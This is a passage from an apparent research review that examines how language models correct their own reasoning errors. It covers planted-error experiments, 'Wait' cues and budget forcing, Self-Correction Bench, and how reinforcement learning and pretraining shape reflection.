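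The position of the inserted text may explain much of the contrast with von Recum and colleagues, whose models had always written at least a tenth of their own trace before the change. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports that distracting text did the most damage when inserted at the very start. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of the original trace, in which the model restates the question, average recovery rose above 83.5 percent for all but two models. The restatement contains no new information, but it seems to give later reasoning something to return to. The full-length texts that Yang and colleagues used also ended with a final answer, so a model could finish without reasoning further.

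### Checking a picture that has changed

A model may announce a check without carrying it out. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this with models that take both pictures and text as input. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures in which a small difference changes the answer, such as an angle of 60 degrees in one and 50 in the other. A model reasoned about the first picture and reached an answer. The researchers then swapped in the second picture, added a sentence in which the model says it will check the figure again, and let the model continue.

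The program processed the whole input again with the new picture, so the model had full access to it. The input also contained the model's own reasoning, which no longer matched the picture. A model that really checked should have found the mismatch.

The table shows results for four of the fifteen models. "Thinking" marks the versions with reasoning training. In a separate test, the new picture was unrelated to the original, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the model noticed.

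| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy on the new picture alone | Accuracy after the swap | Accuracy after the swap, when a user asks for a check | Noticed an unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 69.4% |
| 8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 53.1% |
| 235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| 235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% | 35.6% |

The largest reasoning model detected a completely unrelated new picture only about a third of the time, even though its trace contained a statement that it was looking again. When a user asked it to check in a new turn, it detected the picture 98.3 percent of the time. The model could evidently recognize the new picture, but the statement in its own trace rarely led it to use that information. Doubling the 8B Thinking model's weight on the picture during the continuation raised its accuracy from 36.6 to 54.8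 percent.

The added sentence technically made this prompted revision, so the researchers also swapped the picture at points where the models had written such a sentence themselves. The two Thinking models scored about the same as before, at 35 percent, and the two Instruct models did worse, so the added sentence did not cause the failure.

The models with reasoning training may have done worse because they had written more. The largest one scored 67.5 percent when it kept only the first quarter of its earlier reasoning, about twice its score when it kept all of it. A complete argument with an answer at the end is hard for a model to abandon, as were the full-length texts in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

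### Why a model's own errors are harder to correct

R1 reached the right answer after 89 percent of the errors Silver and colleagues planted on GSM8K, but in the natural traces Chen and colleagues studied, it rarely corrected a wrong answer it had already stated. This gap may partly reflect the different problems and versions of the model used in the experiments, but there are also two general reasons to expect it.

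Planted errors are usually in steps the model can do, while its own errors are mostly in steps it often gets wrong. Suppose a set of problems has 90 easy steps, which the model gets right 95 percent of the time, and 10 hard ones, which it gets right 20 percent of the time. On average it makes 12.5 mistakes of its own, 8 of them on hard steps. If it redid each of those steps independently, it would fix 47 percent of the mistakes. If a researcher planted errors in the steps it had got right, the same model checking in the same way would fix 93 percent.

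The second reason is that a planted error is usually easier for the model to notice. A model writes a step because that step was likely given the text so far. When it rereads the step, the same question and earlier reasoning still make the step look right. A planted error is usually text to which the model would have given a low probability, so it conflicts with what the model expects. In Tsui's experiments, which also add a cue, models wrote far more words of correction when the errors were presented as someone else's. The conflict is smaller for a natural error that comes from an unlucky sample at a high temperature, but a model should still find that error nearly as easy to correct as a planted one.

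The incorrect texts that Yang and colleagues used are closer to natural errors, because a smaller model from the same family wrote them while trying to solve the question. The larger models seldom recognised these texts as wrong and often failed to recover from them. This fits the explanation, but the texts were also long and came from questions that the smaller model had found difficult, which could also account for the result. Silver and colleagues suggest a cleaner test in which the planted wrong steps are ones that the model itself considers likely. This requires the model's token probabilities, which the services they used to run the models didn't provide.

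## The same model with and without a cue to reconsider

Tests with planted errors show whether a model corrects a mistake unasked. If researchers run the same text again with a cue such as "Wait" after the mistake, they can also see whether the model could have corrected it but didn't. This comparison can be hard to interpret because the cue also makes the model write more, and extra reasoning can improve an answer by itself.

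### The same error in two places

Self-Correction Bench, in which Tsui places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, has three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as that C is the letter after A.
- 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 made one mistake and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models had really made.

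The tested models ran at temperature zero and could write up to 1,024 tokens. Tsui compares the two conditions with a ratio called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the GSM8K errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1 percent. A model that did equally well in both conditions would have a blind spot of zero.

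The average blind spot of 64.5 percent for 14 models without reasoning training covers very different cases. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.1 and 2.0 percent, so a gap of 16 points produced a blind spot of 88.9 percent. When the trivial errors were in the models' own turns, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of them, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4 percent.

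Tsui argues that a model with a large blind spot has the knowledge to correct the error but doesn't use it. This is convincing for a question like 1 + 1, but the two conditions also differ in what the model has to do next. The model must write a reply after a user's message, whereas it can end its turn after its own finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where the turn ends.

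### Adding "Wait" after the error

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent. The table shows average accuracy across the 14 models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K errors | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
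| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

All three words helped a great deal, and on the trivial questions "Wait" worked even better than moving the error to the user's message. Each word both stops the model from ending its turn and suggests that something is wrong. Testing a neutral continuation such as "So" would help separate these effects, but Tsui tested only words that often introduce a correction.

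The next table compares prompted revision in ordinary models with spontaneous reflection in their reasoning counterparts. It shows accuracy on the benchmark, averaged over the three sets, with the error always in the model's own turn. Each Qwen pair is the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Ordinary model | No cue | With "Wait" | Reasoning version, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
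| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

With one added word, most of the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning versions. This suggests that, on these errors, reasoning training helps mainly by making the model reconsider without a cue. The result may not extend to harder tasks, because the limit of 1,024 tokens is short for a reasoning model and most of the errors are in steps that the models can do.

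Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the results don't measure how often the cue makes a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model that abandoned its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would score well.

### Errors the models had made themselves

Tsui also tested recorded mistakes that three of the models had made and left uncorrected. Accuracy on these is zero by definition when the error is in the model's own turn. When the same text came from a user, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of the mistakes, depending on the model and the collection of mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 9.9 percent of 274 mathematical mistakes from one collection, compared with 65.2 percent of the planted GSM8K errors that also came from a user. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised its score only to 12.4 percent.

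Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model could also have made some of these corrections by solving the problem again, without recognizing the mistake. Either way, the large blind spot on planted errors indicates little about how many real errors a model would fix if they were presented as someone else's. Moving the text to the user's message did not help with about nine in ten of the real errors, and Tsui reports no test of "Wait" on them.

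### Training a model to correct itself, and steering it

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to train ordinary models. In five widely used collections, the typical response contains none of the words Tsui counted as signs of correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The typical response contains 30 of them in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Those responses are much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

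To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces of up to 1,024 tokens each. The average blind spot fell by 76 percent.

| Error set | In the model's turn, before → after training | In the user's message, before → after training | Blind spot, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
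| GSM8K errors | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

Part of the improvement in the first two rows comes from the trained model doing worse on users' errors, which shrinks the ratio without any gain in self-correction. The rise in the first column is much larger, though, and the traces taught the model little about these problems, since more than 98 percent of them were not about mathematics. The model had evidently learned a general habit of reconsidering. DeepSeek's two Llama models trained on 600,000 reasoning examples showed a similar reduction, 84.1 percent on average.

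Tsui then looked inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the difference between the two conditions. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference over many examples. This average is a direction that corresponds to the change of role. Subtracting it from the activations at layer 13 should make the model process its own error more like a user's.

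This worked fairly well. On the GSM8K errors, subtracting three times the direction raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, and subtracting five times raised it to 31.4 percent. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, and the opposite direction brought accuracy close to zero. Qwen rose from 19.0 to 60.8 percent at the strongest setting. Both models stayed well below their scores for errors in the user's message. The direction from the GSM8K errors also worked on the harder problems, so it isn't specific to one set of questions. Too strong a push could reduce accuracy. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 48.6 to 27.3 percent between the third and fifth steps in strength, and it sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting itself.

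If "Wait" worked the same way, adding it should shift the activations in the same direction. The shift was equivalent to subtracting only 0.09 times the direction in Llama and 0.01 times the direction in Qwen. "Wait" must therefore work mostly in some other way, at least in these two models. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that reconsideration usually follows such words.

### Spontaneous shifts in a million traces

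D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared spontaneous and prompted revision on whole problems instead of planted errors. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and saved copies during training. Each copy answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures. The questions came from MATH-500, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars on a grid to free one of them. A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a phrase expressing reconsideration and GPT-4o judged that the model had then changed its plan.

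The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced 723,200 of the traces. Those with a shift were right 2.57 percent of the time, compared with 16.44 percent for the rest. This comparison is misleading, as the breakdown by task shows.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
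| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83 percent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. Even if shifts made no difference on any task, the pooled accuracy of shifted traces would be only about 5 percent. The result for mathematics is more informative. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, accuracy was 8.3 points lower in traces with a shift. On crosswords it was 3.3 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lower accuracy in mathematics may only reflect attempts that had already gone wrong before the shift.

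The shifts were also less spontaneous than the term suggests. The mathematics prompt tells the model to repeat its steps if it finds an error, and to finish by checking the result. In the crossword prompt, if a check fails, the model must begin its next attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" and then explain what went wrong. The prompt includes a worked example in which a first attempt at the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" fails and a second gives INSOLE. The same clue appears among the paper's sample shifts, and the model's solution copies the prompt's almost word for word. In at least some of the crossword shifts, therefore, the model was imitating the prompt.

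The mathematics prompt also limits the model to 750 tokens, so a model that drops one method halfway through may have too few left to finish another.

### Conflicting figures for DeepSeek-R1

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to check that shifts were also rare in models other than their own. Their main text gives R1's shift rate on MATH-500 as 0.00 to 0.25 percent, depending on temperature, but the detailed results it refers to give 4.70 to 5.17 percent. The summary table's figure of 4.96 percent matches the detailed results, so the main text is probably out of date.

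The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 at temperature 0.7 conflict in a similar way. The main method finds shifts in 2.2 percent of traces. A looser method requires only a phrase of reconsideration, without a change of plan, so it should find more shifts, but it finds them in only 1.2 percent. Shifts are rare by either count, but the exact rates are unreliable.

R1's low accuracy is a bigger concern. It was right in 54.3 percent of traces without a shift and 20.4 percent of those with one, or about 53 percent overall. DeepSeek reports 97.3 percent for R1 on MATH-500, a figure that Muennighoff and colleagues list beside their own results. The most likely cause of the gap is the 750-token limit, because R1 often writes thousands of tokens, though strict answer matching and an unfamiliar format may have contributed. Stopping so early gives R1 little opportunity for the kind of reflection it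 is known for, so these results are weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

### What the triggered second pass shows

For the prompted condition, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The cue raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, with 50,574 wrong answers corrected and 23,500 correct answers made wrong.

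It isn't clear whether the model was revising its first solution, because the paper describes the second pass as a new query with the sentence appended and doesn't plainly state whether that query includes the first solution. If it doesn't, the second pass is a fresh attempt with a slightly different prompt. An unchanged prompt would give the same accuracy on average, so the gain would have to come from the added words. Those words may have helped without causing doubt. "Let's think this through step by step" is close to the wording that produces ordinary chain of thought, and five paraphrases of the original prompt gave accuracies from 36.6 to 40.0 percent at one stage of training.

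If the second pass does include the first solution, the model gets up to 750 more tokens to continue unfinished work or put an answer in the required form. Either would raise the score even if the model noticed no error. A second pass with the first solution but no cue would measure this effect, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report no such pass. They tried three other cues, but these also tell the model that its reasoning is or might be wrong.

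The gain doesn't hold for every model either. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55.1 to 61.1 percent on a smaller sample, but Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 44.2 to 40.0 percent, with 27,106 answers changed from wrong to right and 36,439 from right to wrong. The abstract's claim that triggered shifts "reliably" improve accuracy under uncertainty is therefore too strong.

The role of uncertainty is also doubtful. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured it by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. On MATH-500, the cue helped most on the fifth of answers with the highest entropy, but those answers were also wrong more often, so there was more to correct. The last column below shows the gain that the identity for recovery and harm predicts if both groups have the rates from the main experiment, 23.3 and 22.8 percent.

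| First answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) | Predicted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain fifth | 19.7% | 35.1% | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| The rest | 35.9% | 41.8% | 5.8 | 6.7 |

Starting accuracy alone accounts for most of the difference, and the paper's regressions support this. After controlling for the question and for whether the first answer was right, they show no significant relation between uncertainty and accuracy after the cue in either Qwen model on mathematics. In Llama, higher uncertainty is associated with slightly lower accuracy. Only a small test, with 500 pairs of answers per cue, found a strong positive relation. Entropy could still help someone choose which answers to revise, but mainly as a rough guide to which ones are wrong.

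### Keeping a model from stopping

Budget forcing, a technique from s1, adds "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop reasoning. This happens within a single trace, so the model's earlier reasoning is certainly in its context. Muennighoff and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Adding "Wait" up to six times then raised the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0 to 56.7 percent.

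That rise amounts to two more problems solved out of 30, in runs at temperature zero. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also report that majority voting could not match the trained model. However, the votes came from the original Qwen model, so the comparison mixes the benefit of reasoning training with any benefit of longer reasoning.

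Budget forcing can also shorten a trace by ending it at a token limit. Accuracy can then appear to rise with length because unfinished reasoning gives worse answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the reported relation between length and accuracy to this cutoff effect. Adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. On most problems the models repeated their earlier answers, and on some they switched back and forth between answers.

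More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Budget Internalization* trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens. After this training, longer reasoning no longer brought the usual improvement. Reopening the model's traces with "Wait" made it use more tokens but did not restore that improvement. A model trained to finish within a limit may have little left to do when a program makes it continue.

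### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Repeated cues can do real harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, applied budget forcing again and again to three small models trained on R1's traces. In all nine combinations of model and mathematics test, accuracy first rose and then fell. The smallest model's results on GSM8K show the size of the effect:

| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
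|---|---|
| 385 (no added "Wait") | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote among independent attempts instead gained about 10 points over a single ordinary attempt.

Ghosal and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by growing randomness. They had the model answer several times after each "Wait" and found that its answers became much more varied. To show why variety could help at first, they use a simplified model in which answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the reward follows another with standard deviation r. If the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart, then

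expected reward = exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²))) / √(2π(s² + r²))

When r = 1 and d = 3, the model's usual answer is well off target. If its answers barely vary, the expected reward is about 0.004. The reward peaks at 0.081 when s is about 2.8, because some answers land near the target, and falls to 0.038 when s is 10, because most answers land far away on either side. If the usual answer is already on target, any extra variation lowers the reward.

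Ghosal and colleagues go too far when they call the early gains an illusion on this basis. An answer to a GSM8K problem is a number that is either right or wrong, with no credit for being close. Random answers would seldom be right, so randomness is unlikely to explain a five-point gain. The first extra "Wait" may well have led the model to correct some slips or finish some incomplete solutions. Longer reasoning could produce both the greater variety and the changes in accuracy without one causing the other.

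The explanation is more plausible for the decline. If the recovery and harm rates were constant, accuracy would approach a single limit. Instead it rose and then fell for a long stretch, so the rates must have changed as the trace grew or differed between questions. For instance, the model might fix its easy errors within a few rounds but keep changing right answers to wrong ones in every later round. Each "Wait" comes when the model would otherwise have stopped, and once the easy errors are gone, a growing share of these cues prompt it to reconsider a right answer.

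The experiment covers models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of which learned its reasoning habits directly from reinforcement learning. Stronger models might tolerate more interruptions, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test any.

### Banning the words

If words like "Wait" cause useful corrections, stopping a model from writing them should lower its accuracy. A program can make such words less likely by lowering their probability before it picks each token. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that blocks them completely. To choose the words, the researchers ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME 2025 problems, split the traces at blank lines and listed the 15 most frequent reflection words, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". They report that blocking these words shortens reasoning while keeping performance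 acceptable.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested a penalty on a similar list in the smallest R1 model. The model lost little accuracy at any of five difficulty levels and wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. In the same study, inserting one "wait" made the model about 100 times as likely to write the word again over the next 20 positions. This could be one reason repeated budget forcing leads to loops.

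These results show that a model can do without words like "Wait", but not that it can do without reflection. A model that can't write "Wait" can still begin a sentence with "Let me check" or correct a step silently, as happened in most of the recoveries that Jia and Mu recorded on GSM8K. The penalty also removed ordinary words such as "but", "maybe" and "okay", which have many uses besides reconsideration. To find out whether reflection is necessary, researchers would have to count the corrections the models still made.

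### Separating the word from the extra tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best available control. They blocked the end marker twice and varied what they added in its place. In one condition they added nothing, so the model had to continue without a cue. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
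| Continues, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Continues after "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Continues after "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Continues after "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Compared with forced continuation without a cue, "Wait" gained one AIME problem, 14 MATH-500 problems and nine GPQA questions, so the wording seems to matter when a model is forced to continue. Compared with letting the model stop, "Wait" gained only one AIME problem, four GPQA questions and nothing on MATH-500. Much of its apparent advantage over continuing without a cue comes from avoiding the harm that forced continuation does by itself. "Hmm" did as well on two of the three tests, so the benefit isn't unique to "Wait". The paper doesn't report token counts by condition, and with one run per condition, differences of a few questions could be due to chance.

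Tsui uses a different kind of control, raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 on the harder problems. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 20.0 to 20.6 percent without a cue and from 50.4 to 51.9 percent with "Wait". The larger limit made almost no difference without the cue. Here the cue helped by making the model start checking, although checking still takes tokens.

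How much the cue helps thus depends on what the model would have done without it. An ordinary model that has just finished writing a wrong answer will often stop, and "Wait" can lead it to correct an error well within its ability. A reasoning model has usually checked its answer before it tries to stop, often several times, so another cue mostly leads it to confirm the answer again or make a change that is about as likely to hurt as to help.

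None of these experiments compares a cue with a neutral continuation of equal length on a natural mix of right and wrong answers. Such a test could reopen the same traces with "Wait", with a neutral word such as "So", and with no added word, giving each continuation the same number of tokens. Comparing "Wait" with "So" would measure the effect of the doubt that "Wait" expresses, and adding a fresh attempt of the same length would show whether starting over works better than continuing.

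## How training produces reflection and whether it can teach correction

Reasoning training makes models more likely to recheck their work without a cue, but a rise in accuracy after training can have several causes. In the egg problem, a trained model might multiply 4 by 24 correctly the first time, which leaves nothing to correct. It might write 86, notice the error and change it to 96. Or it might write "wait" more often and still answer 77. Few training studies directly measure whether models repair their errors.

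### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

The idea that reflection can arise from rewards alone comes mainly from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that *Nature* later published. The report's R1-Zero model started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but didn't say how to reason. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A rule-based reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. Training then made responses more likely if they scored above the average for their question and less likely if they scored below it.

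Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent and the responses grew much longer. Three experts had chosen ten words as signs of reflection, including "mistake", "check" and "wait", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000.

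These results cover wording, length and accuracy, but not how many wrong answers the model repaired. The report's famous example doesn't show a repair either. While solving an equation, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The printed lines before this remark are correct, the model then repeats the same first step, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer. The timing of the increase in "wait" is also hard to interpret because, at step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

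### Reflective phrases before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for reflection in base models, including V3-Base. They sampled answers to 500 MATH questions and counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as reflective. Nearly all the base models produced some reflective responses. In one, V3-Base wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

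R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened a behavior that the base model already had. To test whether reflection improved accuracy, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries and sampled 100 new responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Reflection that made no difference would produce roughly this result, but the comparison could also hide a benefit, because a model may reflect when an attempt has already gone wrong.

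The rise in reflective words is harder to interpret because responses also grew longer. R1-Zero's correct responses were eight times as long as V3-Base's, at 4,965 characters against 621. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, a five- to sevenfold rise could mean that they became slightly rarer as a share of the text. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

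Responses can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to reflection. Liu and colleagues found a bias in GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero. The version they analysed divides each response's score by its length, so a wrong response with a score of −1 is penalised 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such division, so it isn't clear how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

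### Where "wait" comes from

More recent evidence shows that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without teaching a model to write "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 training runs starting from base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B reached 91.4 percent accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it.

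Training on reasoning traces had a very different effect, since 13 of 14 models learned to write "wait" this way from bases that lacked it. The open model OLMo-3-7B shows when this can happen, because its developers published versions from each stage of training. It wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining, and 4.03 times after a second stage that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. R1-Zero may have followed a similar path, since V3-Base already wrote "wait" sometimes. However, the largest model in the 18 runs had 32 billion parameters, so the runs provide little evidence about training at R1-Zero's scale.

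*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1's training in which the model developed complex self-correction without R1-Zero's conversational tone. Kou and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did not write "Wait" once in three million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

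To test what "wait" signals, the researchers gave OLMo-3 a series of correct steps and the same steps with a planted arithmetic error, then recorded how often the word appeared in the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3-7B | After a planted error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model reacted to many more errors after training, with only a small increase in false alarms. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have both improved the model's detection of simple errors and made "wait" more common. The test doesn't measure whether the model then fixed the errors.

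Kou and colleagues also showed how unreliable automatic labels can be. Labels from one language model showed the rate of revision falling from 26.0 to 12.9 percent during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, while human experts' labels for the same 60 sentences showed it rising from 1.3 to 15.9 percent.

### Correction during pretraining

Models can correct some errors before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, on six tasks in mathematics, code, logic and factual knowledge. Some tests used planted errors, and others used a model's own faulty reasoning on questions that every version of the same size had got wrong. The study added "Wait," after the faulty reasoning and let the model continue, so these were mostly tests of prompted revision.

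Of the 240 combinations of version and task, 231 included at least one corrected planted error and 154 at least one correction of the model's own error. One correction is a very low threshold, since the GSM8K set alone contained 9,070 planted errors. A more informative result is that models recovered from more planted errors as pretraining compute increased, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 depending on the task. For their own errors, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.69, although the models explicitly acknowledged those errors more often. They seemed to learn to acknowledge mistakes before they could reliably correct them.

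On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, the researchers compared "Wait," with no cue and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a cue, recovery improved with pretraining, mostly without any mention of the error. Accuracy with the plain "Wait," was close to a weighted average:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × M + (1 − e) × S

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error, M is the accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake", and S is the accuracy of silent recovery without a cue. If e is 40 percent, M is 60 percent and S is 20 percent, the formula gives 36 percent. The pattern suggests that "Wait," helped mainly when it led the model to acknowledge the mistake. Like Tsui's benchmark, the test contained only errors, so it cannot measure a harm rate.

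### Habits that reinforcement learning can strengthen

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

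Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B solved similarly few of the puzzles at first. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent. From the start, Qwen was more likely to check its results and back out of failed approaches, and it did both more often as training went on, while Llama rarely did either.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

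| Llama's examples before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that check results and backtrack | Similar to Qwen's or better |
| Similar solutions, all with wrong answers | The same as with correct examples |

The placeholder text ruled out extra length as the explanation, and the wrong solutions showed that Llama could learn the habits without correct answers. The benefit didn't depend on Countdown examples either, since Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text selected for these habits and rewritten as worked answers. A control set without the habits helped little.

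Gandhi and colleagues measured final accuracy and had GPT-4o-mini count the habits. Neither measure shows how often a model repaired an answer it had treated as correct. In Countdown, a player normally tries a combination, sees that it misses the target and tries another, so much of the backtracking is ordinary search. Errors are also unusually easy to spot, because the player only has to compare the result with the target. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried one combination after another.

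### Learning from mistakes and their fixes

When a program writes all the training data, researchers can control exactly which mistakes it contains. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in a school. They kept the arithmetic simple, so the usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depended on. They trained some models on error-free solutions and others on solutions with inserted mistakes, each immediately followed by a correction.

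With the same number of training tokens, the models trained on solutions with mistakes and corrections reached higher accuracy, even though these solutions were longer and so they trained on fewer problems. This was true even when about half the steps contained an inserted mistake. The models usually wrote correct solutions rather than learning to make these mistakes, and they corrected their occasional errors without being prompted.

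Detecting mistakes was much easier to teach than correcting them. After pretraining on error-free solutions, a small amount of further training let a model detect errors with over 99 percent accuracy. That figure overstates how well the model finds errors, because most steps are correct. In a related test, a simple classifier using the model's activations was also 99 percent accurate overall, but detected only about 60 percent of the model's own mistakes. Even so, regenerating each step the classifier flagged improved the model's accuracy.

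Training a small number of additional weights on mistakes and corrections did not significantly improve a model that had learned only from error-free solutions. Retraining all its weights worked if there were enough examples, but Ye and colleagues say this is close to doing more pretraining. They recommend including corrections in the pretraining data. The mistakes don't have to be realistic, since inserting a later step too early and then giving the right one worked nearly as well as using realistic ones.

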